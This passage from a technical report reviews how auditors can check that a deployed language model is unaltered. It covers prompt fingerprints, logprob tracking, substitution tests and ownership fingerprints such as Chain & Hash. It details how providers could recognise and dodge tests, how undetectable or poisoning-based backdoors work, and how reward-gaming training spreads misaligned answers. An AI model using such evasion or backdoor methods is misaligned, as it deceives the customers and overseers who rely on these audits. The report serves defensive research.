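RESF's false positive rates also fall on all five models, for example from 1.52% to 0.54% on the smallest Qwen. A swap can't explain these drops. On Mistral the rate is 0.24% for one prompt and 0.01% for five. If those figures were swapped, each prompt would have a rate of 0.01%, and five prompts together could not reach 0.24%.

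Hu and colleagues describe RESF's procedure for one prompt but give no rule for combining the results of five. The two obvious rules don't reproduce their results. For the Mistral model with LoRA fine-tuning, one prompt detects 32% of cases, and the reported rate for five is 97.8%. Five randomly chosen prompts would detect about 85% of cases if a single alarm were enough, and about 19% if at least three had to agree.

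A test that pooled the evidence from all five prompts could both raise detection and reduce false alarms. The RESF results may therefore be genuine, but a reader can't reproduce them from the published procedure. An owner who plans to use five prompts with either method should first run the complete check many times on an unaltered copy of the model and count the false alarms.

### Why the two sets of results can't be ranked

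ESF's detection rate of 99% or more with five prompts is not directly comparable to B3IT's AUC of 0.9, because the methods were tested on changes of very different sizes. For ESF, Bai and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps at ten times TinyChange's learning rate. The longest run in the first TinyChange study had 512 steps, and many of the altered copies had far fewer. ESF might do much worse on a model fine-tuned for one step at the lower rate.

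The scores also measure different things. A detection rate describes one decision rule with one false positive rate, while an AUC covers every possible threshold. Averages can also hide failures, since an average AUC of 0.9 could come from a test that separates 80% of the altered copies perfectly and does no better than chance on the other 20%.

In the published work considered here, the B3IT study is the only later direct comparison on TinyChange, and it does not include ESF or RESF. *DistDNA* cites both methods, but its experiments compare other ways of identifying models. A fair ranking would require testing all four methods on the same altered copies, with the same number of requests and the same false positive rate.

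### A year of hourly checks

Hourly tests with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year on a single endpoint, and about 45 a day across the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. That daily total is more than the 37 suspected changes they found in over four months, which explains why they used a much stricter rule for live monitoring.

A tester who checks an endpoint hourly needs a false positive rate of about 0.011% to average one false alarm per year. Such a low rate can make the test much less sensitive. Suppose the scores of altered and unaltered models follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC for a particular change is 0.9. At a false positive rate of 1%, each check has about a 30% chance of detecting the change. At 0.011%, the chance is about 3%, and the average wait for an alarm is 33 hours.

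Requiring two alarms in a row works better for changes that last. With the 1% threshold, an unaltered endpoint would produce two consecutive alarms about 0.9 times a year, while the altered one would produce them after about 14 hours on average. These figures assume that errors in different hours are independent, but an unrepresentative reference record could cause a long run of false alarms. The tester should therefore collect the reference answers over several days and at different times of day.

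ESF and RESF are poorly suited to hourly use, because at five new secret prompts an hour even ESF's larger supply would run out in just over four days. An owner could instead run logprob tracking or B3IT every hour and save the secret prompts for investigating alarms.

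## Providers that recognise the test

The detection rates reported so far apply only if an endpoint answers test prompts with the same model it uses for everyone else. A dishonest provider can keep a copy of the approved model, send anything that looks like a test to that copy, and serve the altered model to ordinary customers. The tester then receives answers from the approved model, and analysing them cannot reveal the alteration.

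Keeping the prompts secret offers limited protection because the methods for making them are public. A provider can generate its own and learn what such prompts have in common without seeing the tester's.

### Why sensitive inputs are recognisable

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* makes this argument precise for image classifiers that return only a label. Let T be a distribution of possible alterations, such as a mix of backdoors and quantized copies. The sensitivity of a picture x is the chance that an alteration drawn from T changes its label:

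$$s_T(x) = \Pr_{\theta'\sim T}\left[\hat y_{\theta'}(x)\neq \hat y_{\theta}(x)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for the altered ones, and ŷ for the label. The excess sensitivity is the average for test pictures, drawn from P_F, minus the average for ordinary pictures, drawn from P_G (the bar marks an average):

$$\Delta_T = \bar s_T(P_F) - \bar s_T(P_G)$$

A large Δ is what lets a tester detect tampering with few queries. The theorem states that, however the tester makes the pictures,

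$$\mathrm{TV}(P_F,P_G)\ge|\Delta_T|, \qquad \mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{opt}}\ge\frac{1+|\Delta_T|}{2}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of test pictures and ordinary pictures. BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of test pictures that a filter catches and the share of ordinary pictures that it lets through. Random guessing gives a BA of 50%, and BA_opt is the highest BA that any filter could achieve.

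Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in average that any score between 0 and 1 can have across the two distributions. Sensitivity is such a score, and its averages differ by Δ, so TV is at least |Δ|. The second inequality follows because the best possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

A crude filter achieves the bound on average by drawing one altered model from T and flagging every picture whose label that model changes. MiSentry, one of the five methods in the study, searches for pictures that the original model and a collection of altered copies label differently. The filter would catch 20.8% of MiSentry's pictures and let through 92.9% of ordinary ones, for a balanced accuracy of 56.9%.

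The bound is only a minimum, and it is low. The study estimated Δ from 270 classifiers altered in six ways. Across the five methods, the guaranteed balanced accuracy ranged from 52.9% to 71.1%, so sensitivity alone would help a provider only modestly.

Trained filters did far better. They used the classifier's scores and internal activations, and for some methods the picture itself. When the provider knew which method the tester was using, their average AUC was at least 0.989 for every method.

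Most of that success must come from something other than sensitivity. The 2019 method of He and colleagues has the smallest excess sensitivity, 5.9 percentage points, yet the filter caught 99.8% of its pictures. Under four of the six kinds of alteration, those pictures changed label slightly less often than ordinary ones. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* attributes much of the filters' success to traces that the generation process leaves behind. The theorem doesn't make such traces inevitable, so it doesn't rule out test inputs that are much harder to recognise than today's.

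A provider that doesn't know the tester's method can train a filter on all five. This filter caught between 90.8% and 100% of the test pictures and wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary ones. A filter trained without the tester's method still caught at least 98% of the pictures from the three methods that use similar gradient searches, but only 65.7% of those from MiSentry and 54.4% of those from PublicCheck, which adjusts a compressed representation of each picture instead of its pixels.

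### How many queries a tester then needs

Once a provider filters its traffic, a test picture is useful only if it gets past the filter *and* changes label. The filter trained for MiSentry catches 96.07% of its pictures, and 20.8% of them change label when the classifier has been altered. If the two are independent, the chance that one query reveals the tampering is

$$(1-0.9607)\times 0.208 \approx 0.008$$

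or about 0.8%. For an alteration that changes 20.8% of the labels, a check with five pictures would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 69%. The measured rate per query was lower still, at 0.61%, because the filter was more likely to catch the sensitive pictures than the others.

The table gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels.

| Pictures | Labels changed, no filter | Caught by the filter | Labels changed, with filter | Queries needed |
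|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | 100% | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 99.89% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 98.11% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 96.07% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| He and colleagues (2019) | 13.0% | 99.78% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck, with a filter trained on MiSentry | 29.4% | 24.92% | 22.8% | 66 |
| Ordinary pictures | 7.1% | 1.20% | 7.0% | 221 |

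When a provider knows the method, ordinary pictures work at least ten times as well as any of the five kinds of test picture. The filter catches nearly all the pictures from SDBF and IBSF, the two most sensitive methods.

If a classifier always gives the same picture the same label, a single changed label proves that something is different, so requiring ten changes is demanding. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, a tester needs 493 MiSentry pictures or 42 ordinary ones, which is about the same ratio as for ten changes.

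The figure of 221 queries for ordinary pictures is an average over very different alterations. Quantization changed the labels of 21% of ordinary pictures, while fine-tuning only the last layer changed 0.24%. Without a filter, a tester would need about 70 ordinary pictures to see ten changes from quantization, and about 6,500 to see ten from the fine-tuning. Ordinary inputs are therefore much better at catching crude cost-cutting than small, careful edits.

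Test pictures kept their advantage over ordinary pictures when the filter had been trained on a different method. A filter trained on MiSentry caught only a quarter of PublicCheck's pictures, so the tester needed 66 queries, less than a third as many as with ordinary pictures. This pairing was the best for the tester, and a provider could avoid it by training the filter on more methods.

### Attempts to make the pictures less recognisable

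MiSentry already keeps the entropy of the classifier's output within a range typical of ordinary pictures. In the study, narrowing this range on one classifier from the full spread to the middle fifth reduced the filter's detection rate from 95.0% to 72.4%. It also reduced the share of pictures that changed label from 26.8% to 17.6%.

The tester gains overall from this, although *The Fingerprinting Paradox* presents it as a loss of sensitivity. If filtering and label changes are independent, the share of queries that reveal tampering rises from 1.3% to 4.9%. That is still below the 7.1% for ordinary pictures, although the 7.1% is an average over all nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

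MAZE, the study's own design, also keeps the classifier's internal activations close to those for ordinary pictures and rejects pictures that are too close to changing label. The search found nothing that met these limits for 26.2% of the pictures, so it left them unmodified. The filter caught 76.4% of the rest.

The pictures that MAZE did modify changed label 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.095% for ordinary pictures, so they had almost no advantage left. The study estimates that a tester would need 216 of them to see ten changes, assuming none are filtered out. With the filter, the tester would need about 920, roughly four times as many as with ordinary pictures.

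### Test prompts for language models

All of these experiments used image classifiers that return labels, so applying the results to language models is an inference. The theorem carries over, because its proof requires only that sensitivity lie between 0 and 1. For a language model, sensitivity can be defined as the chance that a test using a given prompt raises an alarm. Hu and colleagues detected 42% of LoRA backdoors in one model with a RESF prompt and 14% with an unoptimised prompt. If unoptimised prompts resemble customers' requests, the excess sensitivity is 28 percentage points and some filter can reach a balanced accuracy of at least 64%.

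A provider could probably do much better by checking how natural a prompt looks. Using a small Qwen model, Bai and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 20.29 for 20-token extracts from the Alpaca instructions and 5,578,468 for their raw ESF prompts. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would score 150,000 on any text, so the Qwen model assigned these prompts a far lower probability than uniform guessing would.

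Raw RESF prompts had an average perplexity of 5,729. Optimised prompts for establishing ownership have the same weakness. *EverTracer* (2025) reports a perplexity above 11,000 for one such method, compared with 48 for Alpaca instructions.

Bai and colleagues argue that ESF is still practical because cloud platforms mostly look for harmful or private output and don't check whether inputs read naturally. That may be true of honest hosts, but a host that has altered a model has a reason to start checking.

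They also tried making the prompts more natural by starting from ordinary text and penalising changes to its meaning. This reduced the perplexity to 65.79, about three times that of ordinary text. One of these prompts detected 27.6% of tampering and five detected 93.4%, compared with at least 45% and 99% for raw prompts on the smallest Qwen model.

Another approach is to scatter the optimised tokens through ordinary text. Hu and colleagues placed four groups of five optimised tokens in 100 tokens of instructions, which lowered the average perplexity to 32.19. Much of that drop is dilution, because perplexity depends on the average log probability per token. If the 20 optimised tokens had kept their perplexity of 5,729 and the other 100 had a perplexity of 21.67, the perplexity of the whole prompt would have been about 55.

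The whole prompt's average perplexity of 32.19 implies that the inserted tokens still have a perplexity of roughly 230, about ten times that of the surrounding text. The low average is therefore weak evidence that a provider would overlook them. Hu and colleagues give no detection rate for these wrapped prompts. Bai and colleagues describe the rates for their version as comparably high but give no figure.

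### Leaked and repeated prompts

A provider that obtains the actual prompts has an easier task. Bai and colleagues split their pool of ESF prompts in half and treated one half as leaked. They trained the last three layers of a small Qwen model while trying to keep its likely first tokens for the leaked prompts unchanged. The detection rate for a single leaked prompt eventually fell to zero, while the rate for an unleaked one fell only slightly.

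If half the pool has leaked, a tester who draws five prompts at random has about a 3% chance of drawing only leaked ones. But a provider that logs its traffic receives every prompt the tester uses, so the leaked share grows with each check.

A provider could instead recognise logprob tracking and B3IT by their query patterns. Their prompts need no optimisation, but it is unusual for a customer to send the letter "x" every hour, or the same short random string several times at temperature zero. The filters in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* ignored timing and account history, which a real provider could also use.

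In their paper on logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues accept that a provider could recognise their queries or replay stored logprobs. But they argue that storing answers to every possible prompt would take too much memory. If a provider covered only short prompts, the tester could switch to longer ones. They add that being caught evading the test would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk might deter a well-known company, but the argument is less convincing for an anonymous reseller.

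Longer prompts would not cost much. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues use, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year with the prompt "x" and would cost about $0.97 with a 33-token prompt. A minimum output of 16 tokens, like the one OpenAI introduced for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, would raise the yearly cost with "x" to about $1.72. Such a minimum makes this kind of monitoring less convenient but still practical. It becomes impossible if the provider stops returning logprobs.

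B3IT doesn't depend on logprobs, and its prompts are easy to replace. In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model among 20,000 candidates. A tester could record answers to a large reserve of these prompts while the endpoint is still trustworthy, then use each prompt for only one later check. But recording the answers takes 50 identical requests per prompt, so a provider that keeps its logs could recognise the prompts later.

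### Substituting only some of the answers

A provider that does not recognise tests can still avoid detection by using a cheaper model for a random share of requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit and full-precision versions of a large Llama model and applied Model Equality Testing. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate it is set to accept for an unaltered model.

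Other tests that use only text struggled to detect a substitute model even when the provider used it for every answer. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers distinguished 8-bit copies from the originals with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.17% on the MMLU exam questions at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. Asking a model its name can't reveal its precision, and a system prompt can make it give a false name.

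*API-TAIL* has since had more success when the substitute is a different model. The tester sends 200 ordinary requests, including real conversations and questions about code and mathematics, and asks each only once. The tester then runs the claimed model over every answer. For the token at position t, the surprisal s_t is the negative logarithm of its probability, H_t is the surprisal to expect if the claimed model had chosen the token, and σ_t² is the variance. The score for the whole answer is

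$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

If the surprisals exceed their expected values by 14 in total and the variances add up to 16, the score z is 14/√16 = 3.5. Temperature, repetition penalties and added system prompts tend to shift all the scores in a batch together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the sum of the scores is closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than an honest provider's settings would produce.

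*API-TAIL* detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of the answers were substituted. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none in the two main comparisons. The highest false positive rate for *API-TAIL* across 26 endpoints judged to be honest was 6.9%. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. *API-TAIL* performed worst when the substitute was an older Qwen model of the same size, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. It never detected this model at 10% substitution and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

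These prompts come from ordinary traffic, so they have no excess sensitivity and their wording doesn't help the provider recognise the test. However, the method needs the claimed model's weights and many more requests than ESF. It is also designed to detect a different kind of change. It accepts some differences in numerical precision as honest settings, and a backdoor would have no effect on requests that don't contain its trigger.

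*KBF* (2026) takes a middle course by using questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, which resemble normal requests and are easy to replace. In its trial, the method caught all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 unaltered controls. But the tester selects questions with stable answers and, where useful, questions that a cheaper model answers differently. To the extent that this selection makes them more sensitive than ordinary requests, the theorem still applies, and a provider could in principle learn to recognise them.

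### Whether log probabilities settle the matter

Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence available from software alone, but too unreliable. When they ran the same models with different versions of the serving software and on two types of Nvidia GPU, the logprobs differed even for the first few tokens. They conclude that no software-only method works reliably and generally against a determined provider, and consider attestation by trusted hardware the most robust alternative.

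Logprob tracking is partly a response to this. Chauvin and colleagues average over repeated requests, which removes much of the noise. If a token's logprob has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of ten independent requests has one of only about 0.03. On models with simulated background traffic, averaging was enough to detect some very small changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

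The reply addresses random noise but not a constant difference between two machines. If the tester's GPU gives a logprob 0.05 higher than the provider's, the difference will still be 0.05 after a thousand requests. Chauvin and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing an endpoint with its own past outputs, whereas Cai and colleagues test whether it matches a reference model running elsewhere.

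Averaging also doesn't help if the provider answers the test from a retained copy, because the logprobs would then be genuine. An auditor with the weights can reduce this risk by recomputing a random sample of answers that real customers have already received, so there is no special test prompt for the provider to recognise.

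## Tampering that leaves the tested answers unchanged

A test can miss tampering even if the provider never recognises the test and sends the tester's prompts to the same model as everyone else's. Chauvin and colleagues count two endpoints as equivalent only if they respond the same way to every possible prompt, but a tester can send only some of those prompts. If the altered model differs from the approved one only on prompts the tester never sends, no statistical analysis of the answers can tell the two apart.

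### A trigger of 128 random bits

Suppose an attacker alters a model so that it obeys any instruction following a secret string of 128 random bits, and otherwise answers exactly as before. The string is just 32 hexadecimal characters long, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A tester who knew the format and tried a billion strings a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the right one. Wrong guesses don't help narrow the search, because a string with 127 correct bits gets the same ordinary answer as one with none.

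Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version. If the attacker chooses the triggers at random, so that any given prompt is one with probability ε, then m queries have at most an mε chance of including a trigger. This holds even if the tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. A tester who samples prompts at random and wants to find a trigger with probability 1 − η needs about

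$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. For a 95% chance, that is about 3,000 queries if one prompt in 1,000 is a trigger, and three million if one in a million is.

Ordinary users won't type a random 128-bit string by accident either. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to get the string into a prompt, perhaps by planting it in a web page that the model reads for another user. Srivastava also discusses conditions that are rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car. More varied tests would help with such conditions but wouldn't help find a secret string.

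### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any trained classifier so that no efficient test that queries the model can detect it. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

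Their backdoor responds to a digital signature instead of a fixed password. The classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, which only the holder of a private key can produce. Let h be a normally trained classifier, h̃ the backdoored one, and A any test that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, can only send queries, and outputs 1 to raise an alarm. Black-box undetectability means that

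$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

where n is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. In other words, the test's detection rate is almost the same as its false positive rate.

A reference record of the original classifier's answers doesn't help, because the proof also covers a tester who can query the original. Even with that access, no efficient method can find a single input on which the original and the tampered classifier differ. Blocking known triggered inputs also achieves little, because the attacker can make new ones, which no one else can do even after seeing many examples.

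The results are much more limited when the tester can read the weights, because the tester may notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues can hide a backdoor from such a tester only in two kinds of network with a single hidden layer: random Fourier features, which apply cosine functions with random weights, and a similar network of ReLU units. These proofs also need stronger assumptions about how hard particular mathematical problems are. None of the theorems is about language models specifically, although the query argument does not depend on the kind of output the model produces.

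An operator who has the approved file could compare hashes to detect a backdoor added to the weights after approval, even if it is undetectable from the weights alone. The undetectability theorems apply to an inspector who has no approved copy and must distinguish a backdoored network from a freshly trained clean one. The hashes would still match if someone planted the backdoor before approval, or if the signature check is in the serving software instead of the network. Attestation that covers the software could expose the second case.

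*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models whose weights the inspector can read. Its theorem requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of making a program unreadable without changing what it does, and assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too. It also assumes a method of hiding messages in text, which the paper does not construct. The paper describes the work as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still describes this kind of obfuscation as impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a result for deep networks with visible weights that holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing power.

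### Backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning

Attackers more commonly create language model backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. This also changes answers to unrelated prompts, so five ESF or RESF prompts could detect at least 96% of backdoored copies without containing the trigger. The prompts detected fine-tuning without a backdoor about as often, so an alarm doesn't show that the change is malicious. The operator can restore the approved weights but still won't know what the trigger was or whether anyone used it.

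*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor installed by poisoning can't have the protection of a digital signature if the defender has the model's weights and enough labelled examples. The attacker trains the model on prompts labelled as triggers or non-triggers until it recognises new triggers. A defender with equally many labelled prompts from the same source can repeat the training and get a model that recognises them too, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that such a defender couldn't learn.

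The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and lists of 16 numbers. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. The attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

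A tester who can only send queries usually has no labelled examples. One example of the 128-bit trigger would reveal the whole string, but without one the tester has to guess it. Kaneko also obtained examples by trigger inversion, which searches a model for text that makes it produce a particular output. This worked reliably for triggers that required as many as eight phrases, and mostly failed for those that required ten. But Kaneko gave the search the exact sentence that the backdoor produces, which a defender may not know.

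### Feeding a model its own answers

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) try to make a backdoored model write its own trigger. They send an ordinary prompt, such as "How do I make coffee?", then use the answer as the next prompt in a fresh conversation, for up to ten steps. They tested clean and backdoored versions of six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts.

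The loop exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of backdoored model and starting prompt (19.2%), covering five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one combination. On the clean models, the loop raised two false alarms, both on Llama 3.2, so its precision was 92% (23 of 25 alarms).

Hasan and Hossain argue that the detection rate per model matters more, because a tester needs only one of the 20 prompts to succeed. Counted that way, the loop flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. The only alarm on the backdoored Llama is doubtful. It was in the "surveillance" category, in a chain that began with "What is AI?". Both false alarms on the clean Llama were in the same category, and one was just a mention of surveillance cameras in a list of uses for AI. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both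 false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain chose that cutoff using the same results, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

The method may do much worse against a realistic attack. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 1% to 3% in the attacks that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. They say the loop works because the model starts writing the kind of user messages it was trained on, and most of those were triggers. The triggers were also plain requests, such as "show my login credentials", which a conversation can drift into, unlike a trigger that requires a valid digital signature.

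### A model compromised before the reference record

If someone compromised the model before the tester made the reference record, a perfect match shows only that the compromised model is still running. Developers can screen training data to reduce this risk, but screening each dataset separately may not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

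Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

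In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model can associate German with the task. The clean lists break that association and leave the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

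Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, adding 100,000 clean ones raises L from 3% to 76%. The constants are illustrative, so the similarity to the measured 72% is not evidence for the formula.

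Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that game a grading rule, using a system prompt that asked for such answers. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up 20% of a training set of the same size and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small models, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

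The most useful check is to evaluate the finished model, trained on all the combined data, before approving it. The evaluation should include names, templates and system prompts that appear in only one of the data sources, because any of these could have become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

### Changes served only to some users

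A provider may run more than one version of a model at once. Chauvin and colleagues mention providers switching to lighter models at peak times or choosing a version according to the query. Checks run at busy hours with prompts similar to the customer's own work could catch both.

Tampering that affects only selected accounts is harder to detect. If an insider sends 1% of accounts to an altered model, a tester with one account has a 99% chance of never reaching it, however many prompts they send. Testing from 20 randomly chosen accounts gives an 18% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance requires 299 accounts. If the insider targets a single company, tests from other customers' accounts won't reach the altered model.

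The company should therefore run the test through the same account and access keys as its own application. Recomputing the answers customers received would also work if an auditor has the weights. Attestation could work too, if each customer's software checks it on every connection.

### Changes late in an answer

Logprob tracking and B3IT check only the first token of an answer, and the published ESF and RESF experiments check at most three. Changes to the weights often alter these early tokens, but some changes to the serving software affect only later ones. For example, a provider could begin each answer with the approved model and switch to a cheaper one after 200 tokens. Model Equality Testing would also miss this at its standard limit of 50 tokens.

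A verifier with the weights can check the whole answer with Token-DiFR. Testers without the weights can collect some full-length answers. At $12 per million output tokens, fifty 1,000-token answers a day would cost 60 cents. But comparing them position by position works poorly, because two answers from an untampered model soon diverge, and any matches after that are mostly chance. If an endpoint lets testers supply the beginning of an answer, they can fill in the first 500 tokens and examine the next one. That would catch a change that depends on the length of the text, but not one that depends only on the number of tokens the endpoint has generated itself.

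### Altered tools and retrieved documents

Many deployed models can search the web, look up company documents or run other programs. Someone who plants a false document in a company's search index can change a model's answers without touching the model itself, its system prompt or the serving software. A test that sends the letter "x" never triggers a search, so the model would still pass.

The operator can hash and sign the document collection and the tools' code, then check them whenever they load. It can also regularly test the complete system with questions whose answers depend on particular documents, although this checks only those documents. Live web pages change for legitimate reasons, so a fixed hash doesn't work for them. A log of everything the tools returned would at least let an investigator tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from its sources.

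## Recognising copies of a model after they have been altered

Ownership fingerprints can help settle disputes over stolen models and broken licences. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, cite two cases from 2024. In one, the developers of Llama3-V derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit and withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' answers. In the other, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and it turned out to be a leaked proprietary model that its developer had shared privately for early access.

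An ownership fingerprint can still match after heavy alteration. Llemma is a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on about 700 billion further tokens. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similarity measure on which the two models still score 0.9995 out of a possible 1. That score is strong evidence that Llemma came from Llama 2, but an operator who used it to check that a deployed model was still the approved Llama 2 would also pass Llemma, which is a very different model.

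### How Chain & Hash assigns the answers

An owner can insert a fingerprint by training the model to give particular answers to a few secret questions. The difficulty is showing that those answers were planted. Anyone could note a model's ordinary answers to ten odd questions and later claim to have put them there. Chain & Hash, which Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, developed at Microsoft, takes the choice of answers away from the owner:

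1. The owner writes ten questions, which can be strings of random tokens or natural questions that users would rarely ask.
2. The owner fixes a numbered list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, the owner joins the question, the whole set of questions and the list of answers, and hashes the result with SHA-256.
4. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the answer from the list.
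5. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives each assigned answer with a probability of at least 90%, while penalising changes to its other answers.

If q_i is one question, Q the set of questions and R the list of answers, the number of the assigned answer is

$$j_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256$$

where ‖ means joining the texts together. To claim a suspect model, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function, so anyone can recompute the assignments. The claim succeeds if the model begins its reply with the assigned answer for at least two of the ten questions.

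Changing one word in one question reassigns all ten answers. If someone invents questions afterwards, the chance that the model's existing answers match all ten assignments is therefore about 1 in 10²⁴.

However, the claim needs only two matches, which removes most of this protection. A forger can pick ten questions that the model already answers with phrases on the list. Each phrase has a 1 in 256 chance of being the assigned one, so at least two will match about once in 1,500 attempts. Rewording one question creates a new attempt, and a computer can make thousands per second. Russinovich and colleagues say that nobody can forge a claim without fine-tuning the model, but their calculation covers only a match on all ten. Requiring five matches would raise the number of attempts to about four billion, which is still feasible. It would be better for the owner to register a hash of the questions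 and the list before releasing the model.

If two parties both have valid fingerprints, Russinovich and colleagues look at the earliest public version. Suppose company A publishes a model, B fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and C copies B's version. C's model contains both fingerprints, but A can show that B's model contains A's fingerprint while A's original model doesn't contain B's. This rule doesn't stop a forger who uses questions with ordinary answers, because the original model would give those answers too.

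### The chance of an accidental match

If an unrelated model gives each assigned answer with probability p, the chance of at least two matches in ten is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{10}-10\,p\,(1-p)^9$$

Russinovich and colleagues set p at 1 in 1,000, which is higher than the rate they measured on models without the fingerprint. P is then 0.0000448, or about 1 in 22,000. An owner who screened 10,000 unrelated endpoints would have about a 36% chance of at least one false match. If p were 1%, P would be about 1 in 230.

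Asking the questions repeatedly raises the risk of wrongly claiming an unrelated model. This example assumes that each answer from an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, and that the owner claims a model when at least two of the ten questions match. If the owner asks every question 25 times and counts a question as matched when any of its answers matches, the chance of a false claim is 2.4%. With 270 rounds, it is 72%.

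### What Chain & Hash survives

Russinovich and colleagues state five requirements for an ownership fingerprint:

- **Transparency:** the model remains as useful as before, and the fingerprint is hard to detect.
- **Efficiency:** a check takes few queries.
- **Persistence:** the fingerprint survives changes in how the host uses the model, such as a new system prompt.
- **Robustness:** it survives changes to the weights.
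- **Unforgeability:** nobody else can fabricate a claim.

The persistence test used seven system prompts, including one that told the model to talk like a pirate. Some of these wiped out the fingerprint unless the fingerprint training had included varied system prompts. With that training, the probability of the assigned answer stayed above 99% for random-token questions and averaged 82.8% for natural ones.

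Fine-tuning had a less predictable effect. After training on medical conversations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B needed up to 25 rounds of random-token questions for a 99% chance of two matches, but only two rounds of natural ones. The paper concludes that random-token questions are more robust, but this result contradicts that. The base version supports the conclusion, since it needed at most six rounds of random-token questions and up to 270 of natural ones. A match that takes 270 rounds is weak evidence unless the owner has shown that unrelated models rarely match in as many rounds.

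Converting the weights to 8-bit precision reduced the probability of the assigned answers by less than 2.5%. When GPT-4o reworded every prompt before it reached the model, the probability fell from 99% to 79%. Rewording every answer left two matches out of ten, the number required for a claim. If each question has an independent 20% chance of matching, a single round of ten questions would produce at least two matches only about 62% of the time.

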